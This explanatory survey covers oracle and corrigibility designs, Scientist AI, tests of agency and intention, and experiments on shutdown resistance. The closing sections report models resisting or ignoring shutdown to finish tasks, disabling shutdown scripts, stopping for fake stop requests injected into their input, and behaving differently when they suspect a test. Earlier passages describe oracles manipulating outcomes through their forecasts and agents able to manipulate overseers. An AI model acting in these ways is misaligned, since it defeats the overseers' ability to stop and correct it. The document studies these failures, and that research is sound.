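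An agent's obedience alone doesn't make the result good for the person it obeys. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can be harmful on balance and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. Besides obedience, the guarantee of benefit requires the vigilance and caution conditions from *Human Control*.

A real system would have to learn these utilities from data. Nayebi bounds the probability of a safety failure in one round by C × ε, where ε combines errors in planning with errors in the learned utilities, and C shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen. With the weights above, the margin for deference is only 146 − 145 = 1 point, so C is more than 1, and an ε of one point on a scale of hundreds pushes the bound above 1, where it guarantees nothing. Larger weights would widen the margin but also magnify mistakes in the learned utilities. The bound also uses the largest error over every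 possible history, including situations unlike any in the training data.

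## Training predictors that do not aim at the effects of their answers

The designs discussed so far start with an agent that acts on the world, and then try to keep that agent under human control. Another approach is to build an oracle, a system that only answers questions. An oracle can't move money or run programs, but it can still change the world because people act on its answers.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

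Suppose a startup asks an oracle to forecast its chance of success, and investors will read the answer and fund the startup if the forecast is at least 50%. The startup has a 70% chance of succeeding with funding and a 5% chance without it. The designers train the oracle to minimise its squared error, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the forecast is p and the real chance is q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

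| Published forecast | Chance of success after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.17 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.21 |

Two forecasts, 5% and 70%, make themselves true. The oracle gets the lower error by forecasting 5%, which makes the startup lose its funding. It favours failure because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a likely success, even though nobody gave it a preference about startups. A causal influence diagram of this case has a path from the forecast through the investors to the outcome and the score, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on what investors do.

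The startup example, in which three forecasts are self-fulfilling, comes from Heitzig (2026), *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*. In 1954, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, proved that a forecast can remain correct after publication. Their proofs use a theorem that requires people's reactions to vary with the forecast without sudden jumps. But often several forecasts would remain correct once published, and Heitzig argues that an oracle that picks one of them is acting on the world.

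### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only for answers that nobody sees.

1. The oracle writes an answer. With a small probability, an "erasure" then hides it from everyone for good.
2. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
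3. Without an erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

Let F be the quantity the oracle predicts, o its answer and E the event that the answer is erased before anyone reads it. The reward is I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The answer affects the reward only if it is erased, and then F can't depend on o because nobody has read it. The best answer is therefore E[F | E], the expected value of F given that the answer is erased. Because the reward is always 0 when the answer is read, the oracle answers as if nobody will read it, just as the indifferent agent plans as if nobody will press its button.

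Everitt, Ortega and colleagues explain the design using arrows in a causal diagram. The incentive came from a path that led from the answer, through the world, to the reward. This path is never complete under the design, because no arrow leads to the reward when people read the answer, and no arrow leads from the answer to the world when the reward counts.

Suppose that without any forecast, investors rely on their own research and the startup has a 40% chance of succeeding. The counterfactual oracle answers 40%, so it no longer gains by ruining the startup. But investors who read "40%" withhold their money, and the chance falls to 5%. Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes that no one reads it, and anyone who has read it knows that this assumption is false.

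Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this gap by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the trained network forecasts 6, and the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 once that forecast is published. Only a forecast of 10.5 would come true after publication. The network's error fell to zero on unpublished forecasts but not on published ones.

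A counterfactual oracle works well when reading the answer doesn't change the outcome, as with tomorrow's weather. It also suits warnings. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true. If a dam has a 30% chance of failing when nobody reads the forecast, engineers need that figure, even though it will no longer hold once they repair the dam.

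The oracle can't predict what will happen once people have its answer. It is also limited to questions whose answers an automated system can score after an erasure. For example, if people ask whether a medical treatment works, they have to test the treatment even when they never see the answer, or the oracle will have no incentive to answer well.

Erasing answers also has drawbacks. If 1% of answers go unread, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. People never see those 1,000 answers, even if one was an urgent warning. They can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Holtman proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the model that the oracle plans with. People can then read every answer, but the forecasts are only as good as the model of a world without those answers.

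For questions that a counterfactual oracle can't be used for, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest an oracle whose answers people always read but that must choose from a short list of harmless answers. For example, it could recommend one of several research projects. People would fund that project and a randomly chosen one, and reward the oracle for the difference in results. The short list prevents long manipulative messages, but the oracle can again gain by picking an answer that makes itself true.

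Heitzig would let people read every answer but give the oracle no choice about what to report. The oracle would have to give the smallest range that stays correct whatever part of it readers act on. In the startup example, the range must include 40%, the chance with no forecast, and 5%, the chance if investors act on a forecast of 40%. If investors react to a range no more extremely than they would to the numbers in it, the answer is "5% to 40%". A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast gives "5% to 70%". Both rules remove the oracle's discretion, but the designers have to pick one, and Heitzig leaves open which is better.

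### Training without a stake in the outcome

The counterfactual oracle is meant to be safe even if it is a highly intelligent reward maximiser that would like to escape. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead try to train a system that never develops such aims. They call their design Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor Q, which takes a statement y and a context x and estimates the probability that y is true. The target is the Bayesian posterior

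P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

which is what a prior P_0 implies after updating on a fixed dataset D_n.

A first step sorts the data into facts and claims. Only measurements, program outputs and proofs enter as facts. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the dataset records that the website made this claim on a certain date. Whether the Earth is flat becomes a hidden variable, and the predictor has to find values for such variables that explain the whole dataset, including why people make false claims. Users can then ask whether something is true instead of what a person would write about it. The predictor is meant to explain human goals and deceptions without imitating them.

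Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this sorting, but not a finished algorithm. They also assume that the "is it true?" form keeps its meaning on topics where the data contain almost only claims. They support this assumption with informal arguments and suggest ways to test it.

The training itself must be consequence-invariant. Informally, nothing in it may reward, update or select a predictor because of what its released answers cause. This rules out the startup oracle's training, which scored forecasts on outcomes that the forecasts had influenced. It also rules out choosing between saved versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release.

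The formal definition uses the causal order of events. "The past" means the dataset and everything that could have caused it, while released answers and their effects belong to the future. Let σ be any reshuffling of possible worlds that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Let σQ be the predictor Q with its questions relabelled to match. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every σ,

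ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}),

where ν is the probability that one training step leads from one predictor to the next. The training objective must also give Q and σQ the same score. An objective that favoured answers leading to heads would fail, because swapping heads and tails would change the scores.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a number that moves one step up or down at a time. It moves up with whatever probability the predictor announces, within the limits of 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is correct once announced, so a predictor could steer the number towards 5 by announcing 3/4 below 5 and 1/4 above it. A predictor that is unchanged when we swap up and down can't do this, because it has to announce exactly 1/2 at zero. It could still steer towards zero, because the swap leaves zero in place. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries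 exist. It also applies only to the predictor that training is meant to produce, because a partly trained predictor will almost never be perfectly symmetrical, even if its training is.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It gives the startup a 5% chance when asked about do(announce 5%) and a 70% chance when asked about do(announce 70%). A separate program, the scaffold, decides which forecast to release. Somebody still has to choose the startup's future, but the criteria for that choice are now written in code that people can audit. One permitted criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. Heitzig offers the range rule as another, though the scaffold as designed releases a single number.

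### The guardrail and the bound

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by α or more. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by about 3.7, and the scaffold would withhold it under any reasonable α.

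The guardrail relies on the predictor, so it can fail if training produces a predictor whose answers conceal harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, under the exact posterior, releasing its guarded answers would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe compared with releasing nothing. They bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor as follows.

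1. Group all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss.
2. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts.
3. Assume that training never multiplies the dangerous share of any band by more than a constant C.
4. At every training step, the dangerous share of each band is then at most C × R. Averaging over the bands gives

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

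If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends on the values of C and R, and nobody can compute either in practice.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 conversation turns per user. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors may not be independent, because a neural network uses the same weights for every conversation. If one predictor in a thousand has a general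 blind spot for gradual manipulation, it could make all 10,000 errors, and R would be nearer 10^−3.

The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only through accidental correlations. This argument makes a small C plausible, but invariance doesn't imply that C is small.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
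| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, given that C exists |
| C and R are small | Argued to be plausible |
| Training brings the predictor close to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed, given enough computing power |
| The guardrail would be good enough if the predictor matched the posterior exactly | Assumed |

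The last assumption is needed because many answers that each pass the guardrail could add up to a large risk. A weaker result holds even if C is not small. As computing power grows without limit, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as the posterior would make it. This result applies only in the limit and gives no assurance about any predictor trained in practice.

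Researchers could look for dangerous predictors by training many predictors and attacking them. Finding many dangerous ones in one band would show that R is not small, though finding none would not prove that R is small.

### Exclusions and objections

The bound covers hidden goals in a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest errors from too little data or computing power, adversarial prompts, datasets built to cause harm, several predictors interacting, and agents built on top of the predictor. The posterior may also miss a hazard if the data contain too little evidence of it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

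One objection is that a capable predictor might learn to make the world easier to predict. The reply is that the effects of its answers never enter the training run that produced it. Developers may add those effects to a later dataset as ordinary records, but the current run can't reward the predictor for shaping them. This argument covers one run on one fixed dataset, so it doesn't by itself rule out the problem over a long series of runs in which each predictor influences the next one's data.

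Another objection is that the predictor might have learned things that its answers leave out, which is the problem behind Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem. Bengio and colleagues point to a component that proposes explanations in plain language, which the predictor has to evaluate and use. They accept that beliefs the predictor can't put into words could remain hidden.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a blog post about an earlier version of the proposal, argues that honest answers can be dangerous. For example, someone who asks how to cure cancer might get a plan that involves building an AI agent. The guardrail should block such a plan, but only if the designers' definition of harm covers it and the predictor's forecast includes the result.

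The post also argues that learning the correct causal model requires either acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that some assumptions are easy to justify, such as that causes generally come before effects. The dataset can also include the results of other people's experiments, which are records of interventions. But the predictor can't decide which experiment to run next. The scaffold or a human has to do that, and the critic expects this to leave Scientist AI behind systems that explore freely.

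An oracle is also easy to turn into an agent. A program can query it for the probability that each possible action will achieve some goal, then take the action with the highest probability. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Bengio agreed and called this the next stage of the research. The danger is that a program searching for high-scoring actions will find those for which the predictor's estimates are wrong, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. Bengio proposes having the predictor estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is, and rejecting actions when that reliability is low. According to Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, critics doubt that the approach would be so technically solid in practice, and say it may arrive too late to matter.

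## Testing what a trained system would do in other circumstances

The designs in the earlier sections determine what training rewards, but a trained system can earn those rewards while pursuing something else, and nobody may notice until conditions change. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right end.

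In a causal influence diagram of the training, the agent's reward comes from the coin, but the agent had learned to go right, which earned the same reward on every training level. Friedl and colleagues describe an honest weather reporter and an evaluation simulator that are also indistinguishable in training. To tell such goals apart, someone has to change one factor, keep the rest the same, and see whether the behaviour changes.

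### Does the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of test to decide whether something is an agent. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but it slips in the opposite direction 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time.

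| Change | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes left | If it goes right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The cheese is on the right only 10% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The mouse slips 75% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the mouse switches to going left after each change, it is adapting to the effects of its actions. It needs a chance to learn about the change, for instance over repeated trials, so moving the cheese once without warning does not test whether it adapts.

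A further change tests whether the mouse values its position in itself or only as a way to get cheese. Suppose the mouse now gets cheese at random, wherever it ends up. It no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only for the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these comparisons into an algorithm and prove that it recovers the correct diagram, including which variables are decisions and which are utilities. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents respond optimally to every change and never switch policies without gaining from it.

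Whether a system would adapt to a change, and so count as an agent, can depend on where we draw its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. So the thermostat counts as an agent only when taken together with its design process. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a typical reinforcement learner as an agent, but not the frozen policy it produces. Language models are a less clear case, because they can respond to a change described in their prompt without retraining.

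The test can also expose a mistake in a diagram, such as the one for the recommender with a frozen preference model, which shows no incentive to change the user's opinion. Suppose the developers trained that model on users whose opinions had already shifted. If people reacted to posts differently, the model would differ, and so would the recommender's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the recommender is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. They conclude that the arrows reliably show incentives only if the rules governing the variables, apart from the agent's decision rule, do not depend on one another.

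### Was the outcome a reason for the action?

According to Ward and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome, to a first approximation, if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

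An agent may also act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. The definition therefore looks for a set of outcomes Y such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y as it would have been under π],

where π is the agent's policy and π̂ is an alternative. No smaller set may satisfy the condition, which keeps out side effects. (The full version also specifies the random circumstances in which each outcome is fixed.) Ward and colleagues prove that the arrows allow an intention under the same condition as an instrumental control incentive, namely a directed path from the decision through the outcome to a utility.

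A system can still have a control incentive over an outcome it doesn't intend. The recommender in the first section gains 0.25 clicks per user from the political post's effect on opinions, so it has a control incentive. Suppose users will end up with the opinions that the political post produces, whichever post they see. The apolitical post would then get 0.32 clicks and the political one 0.60, so the recommender would still show the political post. Polarisation therefore doesn't count as intended, although the recommender gains from it. Adding clicks to the set doesn't change this, because guaranteed clicks would be enough by themselves to make the recommender switch.

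An observer can apply a behavioural version of the test without knowing the agent's goals, by guaranteeing an outcome and watching whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that this matches the original definition if the agent adapts optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when the change makes it strictly better off. In CoinRun, the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent. The agent trained on the standard levels still ran to the end, so the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many different places no longer headed for the end of the level, which is evidence that it had been trying to get the coin.

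Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the researchers added to the prompt that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This suggests that the model gave the first answer to get the user to seek help.

Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user. But the added sentence also named the explosive, so the researchers probably changed two factors when they meant to change one. Naming the explosive may have helped the model identify the text, or made it put more weight on avoiding harm.

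### What an adaptable agent must have learned

These tests use changes in the environment to learn about an agent. Two theorems show that an agent's responses to many changes also reveal a good deal about its environment, because an agent can respond well to all of them only if it has learned how the environment works.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, which doesn't affect the environment it is judged on. Given a description of an intervention on the environment, or of a random mixture of interventions, the agent has to choose a policy without retraining. If the best choice depends on the environment and the agent chooses optimally under every mixture, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility, except in rare, finely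 tuned environments.

The proof involves finding the mixtures at which the agent's choice switches. For example, in the garden from the first section, it rains 30% of the time and the sprinkler runs whenever it isn't raining. Suppose an agent gets a point for betting correctly on whether the grass is green.

1. With probability m, someone keeps the sprinkler off. Otherwise, someone paints the grass green. The agent knows m.
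2. Let θ be the chance that the grass is green with the sprinkler off. The grass is then green with probability θm + (1 − m).
3. A good agent bets on green until this probability falls to one half. Since θ is 0.3, it switches at m = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.
4. A researcher who doesn't know θ can watch for the switch and solve for it.

The grass is always green in the undisturbed garden, so an agent that had learned only this would not switch at the right point. Repeating the procedure with other interventions recovers the rest of the model.

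If the agent can fall short of the best expected score by up to 0.05, it might switch anywhere between m = 0.68 and m = 0.75, and the researcher's estimate of θ would be between 0.26 and 0.33. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to a small shortfall, although weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies under such changes.

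*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goal instead of its environment, and allows the agent's actions to change the world. The environment must be finite and fully visible to the agent, its rules must not change, and every state must be reachable from every other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's success rate on each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate.

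The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. For example, suppose a door opens with unknown probability when a robot pushes it. The robot succeeds if it presses the left button and the door then opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or if it presses the right button and the door then opens more than k times. The button it presses shows which result is more likely. If the robot switches from the right button to the left at around k = 70, the door opens about 70% of the time.

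If P is the true probability that an action leads to a given next state, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's behaviour, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one with half the best possible success rate. An agent that pursues long goals must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if it often fails. This does not hold for agents that pursue only the immediate results of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of that kind need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

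They tested the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

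An agent can handle new goals with a less detailed model than it needs for new environments. If two variables always change together, an agent may pursue any goal successfully without knowing which causes which, but it needs to know once someone intervenes on one of them.

The theorems matter for capability because an agent can use the same model for any other goal in that environment. If an overseer's decisions affect how well an agent does, an agent that copes with many changes to her behaviour has probably learned what influences her. It would then know enough to manipulate her, even if it had no reason to.

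The theorems also help somewhat with control. Path-specific objectives and measures of harm need causal models, which designers rarely have but could in principle extract from a capable agent. However, the proofs show only that an agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Extracting the model also requires the agent's responses to a great many goals or interventions, and the published demonstrations use very small environments.

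### Changing the instructions in a shutdown test

The first section left open whether the models that kept running past a shutdown were avoiding shutdown itself or just continuing with their maths problems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research varied the instructions in those experiments. According to Thorstad, Grok 4's resistance fell only from 72% to 67% when the instruction to allow shutdown also covered cases where shutdown interfered with the task, but it fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

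Google DeepMind's 2025 study *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown in a similar test. A model had to request a series of maths problems and then submit all its answers. The third problem came with a notice that requesting the next one would shut the model down. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
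|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No instruction, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The last row is an example of Ward and colleagues' test of intention. The model no longer resisted once it had finished its task, which is evidence that it had resisted in order to finish the task rather than to survive for its own sake. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

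The 7% depends on how the researchers defined compliance. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately, so a model that tried to submit its answers early counted as non-compliant, as did one that tried to disable the shutdown script. The third version also changed two things at once, making the priority clear and telling the model to keep requesting problems, since it had sometimes stopped without doing so. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

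The wording of the instructions can greatly affect the results. Palisade's clarified prompts did not eliminate resistance to shutdown, and in Google DeepMind's version of the test they also worked less well than DeepMind's own prompts. DeepMind concludes that the test is too sensitive to wording to provide much evidence of a survival drive, but does not rule one out.

A commenter on the study objects that the survival drive was never the main concern. The commenter argues that people already worry about a model reasoning that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and that an explicit instruction merely outweighs this reasoning here. One of the researchers replies that a model could resist because of the particular task it has been given or because training has made it generally inclined to preserve itself, and that the first is enough to explain the results. I think both points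 are right. The control experiment is good evidence against a strong survival drive in these models, but an agent with a long enough task would have the same reason to resist for as long as the task lasted.

### Inserting stop requests into recorded work

*ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, tests a wider range of situations. It cuts off the record of an agent's work on a task at a chosen point and adds a request to stop. A model then has to continue from there, and can stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from its authorised operator.

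The researchers used 50 tasks from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests. The table shows how often each model failed to stop. Its last two columns come from smaller experiments on Terminal-Bench without a signature check. The second of these experiments hid a fake request in data that the model read.

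| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
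| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored 23% of the requests it couldn't verify and none of those it could. It also stopped for only one fake request. A developer who saw only the 23% might conclude that the model resists shutdown, when it may have ignored those requests only because they were unsigned. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most genuine requests without a signature, but it also stopped for most of the fakes, so anyone able to add text to its input could halt its work. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the runs without a signature check also left out a reminder and used one position per task and request instead of ten.

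Doubt about the source doesn't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of all SWE-chat failures, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. In one case, Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because its token budget was nearly exhausted, and it treated the order as a reason to work faster. But a stated reason may not be the real one, and the model gave no reason in about half of the SWE-bench failures.

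In the notation of *Human Control*, inserting a stop request is the intervention do(H = 0), so these tests measure obedience directly, including for requests that a model might have prevented in ordinary use. They don't measure whether the human stays vigilant, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a stop would get a perfect score. They also don't measure whether the system shuts down, because they record only the model's response and block any further commands.

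### Tests that look like tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. In 33% of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in Google DeepMind's experiment, it considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. The figure was 89% for failures where it had been told in advance to allow shutdown. This suspicion may have made the model look worse, because it sometimes treated getting around the shutdown as the puzzle. A model that suspected a safety test could also behave better than it otherwise would.

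*ShutdownMod* used two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Adding the shutdown exchange to the SWE-chat sessions raised their average estimate from 0.43 to 0.79. Genuine deployment transcripts averaged 0.81, so the estimates did not reliably distinguish them from the sessions with the exchange. The benchmark tasks averaged at least 0.95 with the exchange. The models under test may be better or worse at detecting evaluations than the two models that made these estimates.

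Results from one setting also may not hold in another. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop 13 times as often on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench. Within SWE-chat, its failure rate was 6.1% overall but 18.2% when the request was a plain instruction to stop. Thorstad adds that the tasks in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments involved no serious harm, so they provide little evidence about what a model would do if continuing would cause a catastrophe.

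All these experiments give a model its goal in the prompt. A model that had acquired a harmful goal during training might resist shutdown more strongly, or only when it expected to succeed. *ShutdownMod* suggests running its tests on models deliberately trained to have such goals, and building tasks in which an agent can influence whether the request is sent.
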